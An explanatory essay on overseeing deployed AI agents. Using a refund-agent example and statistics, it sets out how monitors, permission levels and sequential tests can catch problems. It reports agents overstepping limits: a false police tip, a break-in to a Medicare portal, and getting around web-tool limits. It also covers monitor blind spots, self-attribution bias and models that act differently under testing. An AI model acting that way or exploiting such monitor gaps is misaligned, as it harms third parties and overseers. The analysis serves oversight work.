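The most worrying result for live monitoring is that models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. This doesn't depend on the monitor and agent sharing a model family. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) kept the action the same and changed only its apparent author, and the effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer. An operator can easily avoid some of this bias by showing each action to a separate monitor as somebody else's work, rather than asking the agent in the same conversation whether it did well.

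Even a perfectly impartial monitor could share the agent's blind spots. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of bad refunds in a standard test. If the refund agent makes 20 bad payments, the shop might expect the monitor to miss two of them. But suppose the agent made 15 of those payments because a certain kind of forged receipt fools every model in its family. A monitor from that family could miss all 15. The number that matters is how often the monitor fails on the mistakes this agent makes:

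$$P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{agent makes the mistake})$$

A shop can estimate this by running the monitor on the agent's past errors, including those that customers or accountants found. It can also add checks that don't use a language model. For example, a program that compares each refund with the price of the order will catch a $400 refund on a $40 purchase, even if the receipt looks convincing.

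### What outside evaluators can do

An outside evaluator can examine only what the developer gives it access to. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, wants evaluators to see inside the model. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), it argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes tests based only on outputs less reliable.

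METR's recent work suggests what outsiders can achieve with more access. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had earlier spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several there. METR and Redwood also investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's.

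A developer that gives an evaluator its most confidential records also takes a risk, because it has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its judgement. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

In July 2026, METR outlined how independent researchers could investigate an agent's behaviour after an incident, including the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. METR has also published a proposal with the broader aim of "better informing the public about loss-of-control risks" from advanced AI development. Both concern what outsiders can find out and publish, and neither would let METR lower an agent's level during live deployment, as the shop's clerk can.

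The White House is encouraging another kind of outside observer, the external auditor. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 and agreed on deadlines in December. By 31 December, each must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

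Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding, and Faisal notes that it has no penalties for missing a date. Each company will also hire its own auditor, just as a trial's sponsor usually chooses its own committee. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't give an auditor legal power over an agent's permissions. An auditor who finds a problem will be able to report it, but could restrict the agent only if the company had agreed to that in the contract.

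Developers and operators therefore keep the power to change permissions. OpenAI's automated monitor can stop some customers' conversations, and OpenAI staff can pause the company's own research runs. The shop can change its refund agent's level.

### Programs tighten, people loosen

Because these observers differ in speed and power, it makes sense to divide the work among them. A program lowers the agent's permission level as soon as it detects a warning sign the operator defined in advance. A person then investigates and decides whether to raise the level again. The outside evaluator periodically checks that the program works and that the people are doing their jobs.

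The main argument for this arrangement is that it limits what the agent can do before a person responds to an alert. Suppose the refund agent is at level 4, issuing 60 refunds an hour that average $100, when the monitor raises an alert. If the agent continues for the half hour it takes a person to respond, it pays out another $3,000, or $15,000 if every refund reaches the $500 limit. If the program immediately drops the agent to level 2, it can only draft those 30 refunds. If the alert is false, 30 customers wait longer for their money.

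Half an hour is a realistic limit for deciding whether an alert is false. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI told its responders to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. The rule is useful mainly because it makes pausing the default when a responder is still unsure. But the 30 minutes start when the responder is paged, and harm may already be under way by then. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI rated neither of the October cases at its highest level, so the limit probably didn't apply to them.

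The person is also the slowest part of the system. Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but a person can take 30 minutes to make that decision, about 50 times as long. OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would leave urgent interventions to programs.

Smaller operators have an even stronger reason to automate the tightening of permissions. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before accounting for holidays and illness. A shop is unlikely to pay for that, but it can let the program restrict the agent at 3 a.m. and have the clerk examine the case at 9 a.m.

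Programs also seem to be better than people at noticing trouble in large volumes of work. An earlier OpenAI monitor, built on GPT-5.4, identified every incident that employees had reported among the company's internal coding agents, and others they had missed. That comparison is weak evidence about work the monitor doesn't cover, as the July incident showed.

This division should also cause less approval fatigue than asking people to approve every action. Decisions to raise an agent's level are much rarer, so the clerk can spend an hour on one.

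But tightening can bring the fatigue back. At level 2, someone has to approve every draft, and at 60 drafts an hour, one employee has a minute for each. Reviews would then be rushed just when the shop has most reason to doubt the agent. Dropping to level 3 could be safer if the suspicious refunds are all large, since the agent would keep paying refunds up to $50 and staff could concentrate on the rest. If the queue is unmanageable at every level, the shop should slow the agent down or stop it.

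Tired reviewers also weaken the evidence for loosening an agent's permissions. The clerk raised the refund agent to level 3 after staff had approved 290 of its 300 drafts unchanged. That record could come from careful staff reviewing a good agent or bored staff reviewing a mediocre one. To find out how carefully staff review, the shop can plant, say, five drafts it knows are wrong, making sure that no money goes out if they are approved. Someone who catches only half of such errors would catch all five about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$). If staff miss several, their 290 approvals are weak grounds for giving the agent more authority.

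The clerk can also rely too heavily on the monitor. Three weeks without an alert may mean that the agent did well, or only that the monitor wasn't running or didn't cover that kind of refund. An alert can be misread too. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a marker on alerts that indicates the system has paused a request. The marker confirms only that the system registered a block, so the operator still has to check that the agent stopped. Before loosening the agent's permissions, the clerk should therefore confirm that the monitor was working throughout, and read a sample of the agent's refunds before seeing the program's recommendation.

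Customers could also exploit automatic tightening. A customer who learned which messages set off the monitor could send them on purpose and delay everyone's refunds. To limit the damage, the shop can restrict only the affected conversation when a single customer triggers an alert. It can lower the agent's permission level for everyone only when the warning signs come from several unrelated cases. An attacker with many accounts could still get around this, and then a person would have to decide whether the agent or its customers were to blame.

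## What the observer can see, and how soon

An observer can judge an agent only by the evidence that reaches it. The clerk who watches the refund agent can use six kinds:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | Each refund, with its amount and recipient | Whether the customer deserved it | At once |
| Blocked requests | Attempts to exceed the agent's permissions | Harm within those permissions | At once |
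| Written reasoning | The agent's stated grounds for a refund | Grounds that it doesn't write down | At once, if the software exposes it |
| Outcomes | Whether the goods came back and the accounts balance | Which step went wrong | Days to weeks |
| Complaints | Harm that customers notice and mind | Mistakes in the customer's favour | Days to months |
| Random audits | The error rate across all refunds | Rare errors | When staff have time |

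The arguments of a tool call are the details the agent passes to the tool, such as an order number and an amount. If the log omits them, an observer can't tell a $40 refund from a $400 one. Even with a complete log, an observer who reads one call at a time can miss a problem. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for monitoring agents at work, gives the example of a trading agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and places a trade. Each step is allowed, but the firm's rules require someone else to approve the trade first, and the agent never asked for approval. Only a check on the whole sequence would find the missing approval.

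A blocked request is useful because it reveals a problem before any harm occurs. It may only mean that the agent didn't know its limit, so what the agent does next is more informative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web tool, and others that worked around restrictions on paywalled data. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A list of blocked requests would omit any workaround that succeeded. If the shop blocks a $120 refund at level 3 and the agent then sends the same customer three refunds of $40, the clerk will notice only by reading both logs together.

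Complaints underrepresent errors that favor the customer. A customer who wrongly receives $120 is unlikely to report it, so an agent that is too generous can still draw very few complaints.

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the agent acts on it, but an observer may not be able to see that reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that some kits for building agents let a monitor record much of an agent's planning, while others mostly expose its actions. Engineers may choose a kit for its price or convenience and unintentionally determine what the observer can see.

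Random audits can find errors that left no other trace, but they often miss rare ones. If one refund in 1,000 is wrongful and the clerk audits 200, the clerk has an 82% chance of finding no wrongful refunds ($0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$). The clerk would need to audit about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Counting harm and benefit

A count of harmful actions is hard to interpret without the number of chances the agent had to do that kind of harm. Nine wrongful refunds would be alarming out of 40 but might be tolerable out of 4,000. Once the shop drops the agent to level 2, the agent can't pay any refunds by itself, so a fall to zero in the wrongful refunds it pays is no evidence that it has improved.

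Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows how much it matters which runs an observer reviews. Anthropic audited 141,006 test runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It found that the model had gained access to real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500, across three incidents (Willison 2026, quoting Anthropic's report).

The count was also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as severe. Dividing the known incidents by 481 million would make them look thousands of times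 rarer, even though about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign that the model could reach a real system.

The clerk should record benefits beside harms, as the FDA advises for drug trials. An agent that refuses every claim never pays a wrongful refund, so if the clerk counts only wrongful refunds, the lowest level will always look best. Suppose that at level 4 the agent pays 4,000 refunds within minutes and 12 are wrongful. At level 2 staff might catch ten of the 12, but customers would wait until the next day and staff would spend 67 hours on approvals, at a minute each. With both benefits and harms recorded, the shop can weigh the ten wrongful refunds against the delay and the staff time, and it may still prefer level 2.

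### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 100 of the agent's next 100,000 refunds are wrongful. The shop has a monitor that catches 95% of wrongful refunds and flags only 1% of good ones, which sounds accurate. It raises 95 true alarms. But there are 99,900 good refunds, and 1% of those is 999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

$$P(\text{wrongful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

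Good refunds outnumber wrongful ones by 999 to one, so even a working monitor that flags only a small share of the good ones will raise mostly false alarms.

If the shop lowered the agent's level after every alarm, it would do so 1,094 times, usually for no reason. The shop would do better to hold only the suspicious refund until a person checks it. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 91 hours. If the average wrongful refund is $100, they would save $9,500, so they are worthwhile only if staff time costs less than about $104 an hour.

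The number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether the agent is getting worse. The table compares the original case with two changes, one in the agent and one in its customers:

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wrongful refunds | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1,000 wrongful refunds | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 wrongful refunds, but unusual claims after a sale double the monitor's false alarm rate | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |

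Wrongful refunds rise tenfold in the second row, but alarms less than double. The harmless sale in the third row produces more alarms than the failing agent. The clerk can tell the two apart by checking 100 alarms at random, since about 49 would be real with the failing agent and about five with the sale.

It is harder to confirm that the monitor catches 95% of wrongful refunds. In the original case, the five it misses are among almost 99,000 refunds it didn't flag, so a random audit is unlikely to find them. The shop would learn more by testing the monitor the way it tests its staff, with planted refunds it knows are wrongful.

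### Departures from a baseline

The refund monitor above needs to recognise a wrongful refund. A monitor can instead record how the agent normally behaves and look for changes, which can work even when nobody has described the fault in advance. MI9 includes such a monitor. It collects three types of event: cognitive events, such as setting a goal or reading a stored memory; action events, such as calling a tool; and coordination events, such as messaging another agent or asking a person for help.

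MI9 keeps a separate baseline for each goal the agent pursues, recording how often each event and tool appears and in what order. Without separate baselines, a week with many delivery questions could be mistaken for a change in the agent's behaviour. The agent could also declare a new goal to excuse odd behaviour, so MI9 adopts a new baseline only if the declared change fits how the agent is acting.

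To compare recent events with the baseline, MI9 uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p_i$ is the share of events of type $i$ in the baseline and $q_i$ their share now, then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose 60% of the refund agent's tool calls normally read orders, 30% check the refund policy and 10% issue refunds. This week the shares are 50%, 10% and 40%, which gives a divergence of about 0.11. The clerk needs to compare that number with the divergence in ordinary weeks. If that is 0.01, the clerk should find out why the agent is issuing more refunds and checking the policy less often. For measurements such as response times, MI9 instead uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which assesses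 whether recent values tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones.

Drift may have an innocent explanation. After a product recall, for example, many claims would be obviously valid and need little checking. MI9 therefore treats drift as a reason to monitor the agent more closely or review its permissions, not as a violation. A baseline can't reveal that an agent was bad from the start. Because MI9 adjusts its thresholds to past variation, a slow enough decline might also pass as normal.

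Wang and colleagues tested the whole of MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios, of which 362 were harmless. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and the logs and scored the results. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. It blocked 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the other two. An observer with MI9's results would have known about nearly every violation, but often too late to prevent it.

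The comparison gave MI9 an advantage, because the logs included cognitive events that the other tools weren't set up to use. The result is stronger evidence that such events are useful than that MI9 would do as well with real agents, some of which don't expose them. The test also doesn't show how well the drift monitor works, because Wang and colleagues give no separate result for it and most of the harmful scenarios were attacks, such as instructions hidden in text that the agent reads.

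MI9's reported "false positive rate" of 0.0121% also needs care, because the paper divides false alarms by all detections rather than by all harmless cases, as is usual. The refund monitor would have a rate of 91% by MI9's definition, although it flags only 1% of good refunds. If Wang and colleagues averaged the rate over scenarios, one false alarm among eight detections in a single scenario would be enough to produce their figure. Real harmless work is probably harder to recognise than their 362 invented cases.

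### Agreement among five models

A monitor can also run other models on the agent's task and check whether their results agree. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested this at Stanford on a commercial program that detects bleeding in brain scans. The program isn't an agent, since it only reports whether it finds bleeding. But hospitals can't look inside the product they bought, a problem that operators of agents also face.

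The Stanford team trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding. All five examined each of 2,919 scans, and the monitor counted how many agreed with the commercial detector:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a warning sign. If the monitor had flagged every scan with any disagreement, it would have caught 77% of the detector's errors, but 65% of its warnings would have been false. The team chose stricter thresholds. The monitor raised a warning if no more than two of the five models agreed with a report of bleeding, or if all five disagreed with a report of no bleeding.

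Fang and colleagues then estimated the results for groups of patients in which 30%, 15% or 5% had bleeding. When the detector reported bleeding, the warnings were useful in all three groups. In the 5% group, they could improve accuracy by 38% relative to the detector alone, with false alarms in only 0.14% of cases. When the detector reported no bleeding, the results depended on how common bleeding was. At 30%, the possible gain was 3.4% and the false alarm rate was 1.1%. At 5%, the detector was already right about 98% of the time, so the possible gain fell to 0.41%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. These gains depend on radiologists correcting the errors that the monitor flags.

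The 138 errors on which all five models agreed with the detector are the most worrying. They mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same monitor, says such cases are hard for human radiologists too. It also reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a good average can hide worse monitoring for some patients.

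The shop could copy the method by having five models read each claim and decide whether to pay it. This suits refunds because the answer is yes or no. It would suit a coding agent less well, since five good programmers could write five different programs. The Stanford team had up to 18,370 scans with known answers for training. A shop without such a collection could use general language models, but those may miss more of what the agent misses.

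### A good record of the wrong agent

Accurate evidence can stop being relevant, as it did for the trading agent when the market changed. Shajari's system counts a piece of evidence $e$ at time $t$ only if it is both valid, meaning still sound in itself, and applicable to $X_t$, the present state of the agent and its surroundings:

$$\mathrm{Valid}(e, t) \wedge \mathrm{Applicable}(e, X_t)$$

Suppose the refund agent's developer replaces the underlying model the day after the clerk raises the agent to level 3. The record of staff approving 290 of 300 drafts unchanged is still valid, but the old model wrote those drafts, so they don't show how the new one will handle claims. Under Shajari's rule, an agent doesn't automatically keep its authority after a relevant change, even if it keeps its name and login. The shop would need evidence about the new model to justify level 3.

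Some of the old evidence would still apply. A test showing that the payment service blocks refunds above $50 doesn't depend on the model, and neither does a test of how carefully staff read drafts. The shop can also give the new model the 300 old claims, without paying anyone, and compare its answers with those that staff approved. The comparison might take an hour instead of three weeks, but it would miss some problems, because customers might have answered the new model's questions differently.

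Validity can also fail while the agent stays the same, for instance if staff turn out to have approved the drafts without reading them.

Applying the rule strictly could keep the agent at level 2 for too long. If the developer updates the model every month and each update means three weeks at that level, the agent will spend most of its time drafting refunds. The shop will then be tempted to call every update minor. It could reasonably ask for less evidence after a small change, but the size of a change is an unreliable guide to its risk. The agent in the experiment by Shao and colleagues went wrong through its stored memories, with no change to its model. The shop also has to know that an update has happened, or the clerk will add the new model's refunds to the old model's record.

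### Learning of harm months later

Detection delay is the time between a harmful action and the observer learning of it. In July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description. Its instructions ruled out purchases, new accounts and "destructive" submissions, but not submitting forms in general.

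Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune reports that they had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

The tool call and its arguments were in Anthropic's logs, and a monitor that read them could have flagged an invented witness statement the same day. Most other evidence would have been useless. Nobody complained, the tip had no visible outcome, and the instructions allowed forms, so there was no reason to expect a blocked request. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

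The second case began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, it told the government by emailing a public inbox. Staff read the email the next day, and the agency informed Australia's cyber intelligence service on 15 September.

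Detection took about eight weeks, and OpenAI then took almost four more to tell the people affected. OpenAI says that it wanted to finish investigating first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A better monitor could have shortened only the first eight weeks. Shortening the second delay requires a deadline for passing on a warning before the investigation is complete, and a charter can set one.

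Neither case shows how long detection usually takes. Both were found in a search of old records, and the delay can't be measured for incidents that are still undiscovered.

If the refund agent worked around the clock at 60 refunds an hour, it would issue about 104,000 in 72 days. If one in 1,000 were wrongful, it would issue about 104 wrongful refunds before anyone noticed. These could cost up to $52,000 at level 4, where the limit is $500, but no more than $5,200 at level 3. The shop therefore has a reason to keep the agent at a lower level when evidence arrives slowly, even if its record so far is good.

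Delay can also make that record look better than it is. Suppose the clerk knows of 40 wrongful refunds among the last 4,000, or 1%. If problems usually take a month to surface and the agent issued half of those refunds in the past month, nearly all of the 40 will come from the older 2,000, so a better estimate of the error rate is about 2%.

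## How much evidence a change of permissions needs

Even a complete and honest record partly reflects luck. A good refund agent can have a bad week, and a bad one can issue 50 refunds without a mistake. The amount of evidence the clerk needs to justify changing an agent's permission level depends partly on how often the clerk checks the record.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the shop's staff also handle some refunds, and every week the clerk tests whether the agent's rate of wrongful refunds differs from theirs. If the agent and the staff are equally good, the usual statistical test will still show a difference 5% of the time. But that error rate applies to a single test. If the clerk tests every week and changes the agent's level at the first "significant" result, the chance of changing it because of a false positive grows with each test.

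| Number of looks, each with a 5% error rate | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

The figures up to 20 looks come from the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides, and the last two from *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter. All of them assume equally spaced looks. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, also got about 14% for five looks, by simulating 10,000 trials of two equally good treatments. Five unrelated tests would produce at least one false finding 23% of the time ($1 - 0.95^5$). The rate is lower for repeated looks because they share their earlier data, so their results tend to agree. But with no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is eventually certain.

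Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated one trial in which both treatments had a 30% chance of working for each patient. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had recovered in one and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference by the usual test. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but each group was about two and a half times as large and the difference was no longer significant. Stopping at 143 patients per group would have led to the false conclusion that one treatment worked better.

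Teams that deploy AI agents can easily stop testing just because the results look good so far. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a reliability dashboard and releases its agent when the number looks good enough. Even if the agent is good, the team will tend to overestimate how good, because it stopped checking when the number was high. ICH warns of the same bias in clinical trials that stop early for benefit.

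### Boundaries for planned looks

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians often measure evidence with a z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). A single test with a 5% error rate requires a z-score of at least 1.96 in either direction.

In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed raising that boundary by the same amount at every look. Two years later Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls. For five equally spaced looks, both keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%:

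| Look | Pocock: z-score | Pocock: error rate at this look | O'Brien–Fleming: z-score | O'Brien–Fleming: error rate at this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.634 | 0.85% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.281 | 2.28% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 1.6% | 2.040 | 4.17% |

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary at look $i$ is $a/\sqrt{i}$, where $a$ depends on the number of planned looks and is 4.562 for five looks. If the clerk plans five weekly looks and the agent's z-score is 2.5 every week, a change is justified in the first week under Pocock's boundary but not until the fourth under O'Brien and Fleming's.

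Pocock's method makes early decisions easier but later ones harder, and Pocock himself came to recommend against it. A z-score of 2.2 at the fifth look would pass an ordinary test and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, but not Pocock's. Skovlund found that with five looks, Pocock's boundary reduced a trial's chance of detecting a real difference from 80% to 72% unless the trial enrolled more patients. In a four-look example from the University of Washington slides, a trial needs 195 patients per group with a Pocock-type boundary and 168 with an O'Brien–Fleming type, compared with 165 with no early looks.

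Reaching a decision sooner still has some value. Skovlund applied both boundaries to data from a breast cancer trial that had run for ten years without interim analyses. Pocock's boundary would have stopped the trial after four years, and O'Brien and Fleming's after seven.

### Spending an error budget

Both methods require the observer to fix the number and spacing of looks in advance, which is awkward if the clerk falls ill or the shop has a slow month. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a method in which the observer decides in advance how much of the permitted error they may have used by each stage, and calculates each boundary when the look takes place.

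Stages are measured by the information fraction $t$, the share of the planned evidence that has arrived. The most popular spending rule, for a test in one direction with a total error budget of $\alpha$, is

$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left\{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right\}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the z-score that chance exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. The rule spends almost nothing early, much as O'Brien and Fleming's boundary does. The University of Washington slides apply it to a trial that expects 200 deaths and has a budget of 2.5%:

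| Deaths so far | Information fraction | Budget spent | Boundary (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.29 | 0.003% | 4.00 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 2.5% | 1.97 |

The observer may change the timing of a look, but not because of the results. The method still works if the clerk looks early because of a holiday, but *Sequential Analysis* warns that the error rate can rise again if the clerk does so because the latest refunds seem bad. This restricts an observer whose job is to respond to warning signs.

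A deployed agent also has no planned end, so there is no total from which to calculate $t$. The shop could set a new 5% budget each quarter, but the chance of at least one false finding in a year would then be about 19%.

### Watching without a schedule

Abraham Wald developed a test for continuous watching during the Second World War. The US National Defense Research Committee thought it useful enough to keep from the enemy, so his report of 1943 was restricted and he published only in 1945. The test compares two hypotheses after every observation, by asking how much more probable one makes the data than the other:

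$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{bad agent})}{P(x_i \mid \text{good agent})}$$

Suppose a good refund agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and a bad one 5%. Each wrongful refund multiplies $\Lambda$ by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). If the shop accepts a 5% chance of each mistake, Wald's approximate boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The clerk can conclude that the agent is good after 72 correct refunds in a row, or that it is bad if three of the first 48 are wrongful. While $\Lambda$ is between the boundaries, the clerk keeps watching. An agent with a 3% error rate fits neither hypothesis, and the test could end either way.

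Later methods build on the same ratio. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent is good. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. In general, for a fair bet worth $M_t$ at time $t$, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 gives

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

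The clerk can therefore check the stake after every refund, for as long as the agent runs, and act when it reaches $20. Statisticians call this running stake an e-process.

A confidence sequence gives a range instead of a yes-or-no answer. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate $\theta$ at one planned look. A confidence sequence $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ has at least that chance of containing it at every look:

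$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n \ge 1) \ge 1 - \delta$$

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies these sequences to research on the inner workings of AI models, gives a simple construction. It divides the total error $\delta$ among all possible looks, with less for each later one, and puts a margin $b_n$ on either side of the observed rate:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

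After 300 refunds, with $\delta$ at 5%, the margin is 16 percentage points, compared with 8 for a single planned look. Neither is precise enough for a shop that needs to tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.1% one. Betting gives much tighter ranges when failures are rare. In the method that *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes, the observer runs a separate bet against every possible value and keeps the values whose bet has never reached $1/\alpha$.

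### Recent uses in AI systems

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies a test of this kind to single runs of AI agents. Another model, called a verifier, scores each step of a run. The test calculates how much more probable those scores would be if the run were going to fail than if it were going to succeed, and raises an alarm when the ratio gets too high.

If they knew the exact ratio, the alarm threshold would be $1/\alpha$. In practice they estimate the ratio from a few hundred past runs. They then record the highest ratio reached in each of a separate set of successful runs, and set the threshold so that few such runs would cross it. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives. On one dataset, stopping runs early when they seemed likely to fail preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy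 while using 80% of the tokens.

These were benchmark tests. The guarantee limits only the share of good runs that the monitor interrupts, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Most alarms could still be false if failures were rare enough, as with the refund monitor that flagged 1% of good refunds.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the same mathematics to agents that modify themselves. It uses it in the controllers that accept, stop or restart a change, because each controller repeatedly checks its own statistics. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) covers an older kind of system, the models lenders use, and tests whether a model still separates risky loans from safe ones. The test takes the total number of defaults each month as given, so a general rise in defaults doesn't trigger an alarm by itself. A refund monitor could use the same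 idea to ignore a surge of claims after a sale.

Using such tests to decide what an AI system may do is newer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026) noted that nobody had yet applied them to the evidence organisations use to govern their AI systems.

### What a clean record proves

Often the clerk has no failures to count. Suppose the agent has issued $n$ refunds and all were correct. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

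$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 refunds are all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, and with 3,000 clean refunds it could be up to 0.1%. If verifying each refund takes someone a minute, 300 take five hours and 3,000 take 50. A single wrongful refund among $n$ raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, or 1.6% for 300 refunds.

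The same arithmetic applies to Sadhuka and colleagues' monitor. To be 95% confident that it interrupts no more than 1% of successful runs, they need at least 299 such runs to set the threshold. With fewer runs, their procedure never raises an alarm.

Whether 300 is enough depends on what a failure costs. The shop might tolerate a 1% failure rate with a $50 limit but not with a $5,000 one. (Whether a clean record at one level predicts behaviour at the next is a further question.)

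The rule applies to independent cases, and refunds often aren't independent. If the 300 came in groups of ten similar claims, such as claims about the same faulty product, they would provide less information than 300 unrelated ones. A common correction divides the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 refunds provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. No correction can account for a kind of claim that is missing from the record. If nobody has tried a forged receipt, even 3,000 clean refunds don't show how the agent would handle one.

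The agent also has to stay the same. If its developer replaced the model after the first 200 refunds, only the other 100 are evidence about the current one, and the bound is 3%. A gradual change is worse because the clerk may not know where to start the count.

Missed failures weaken the bound too. If staff notice only half of all wrongful refunds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 apparently clean refunds.

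Finally, the clerk has to choose the 300 refunds in advance. If the clerk instead restarted the count after each failure and promoted the agent after 300 correct refunds in a row, an agent that gets 1% wrong would pass after about 1,900 refunds on average, and even a much worse agent would pass eventually.

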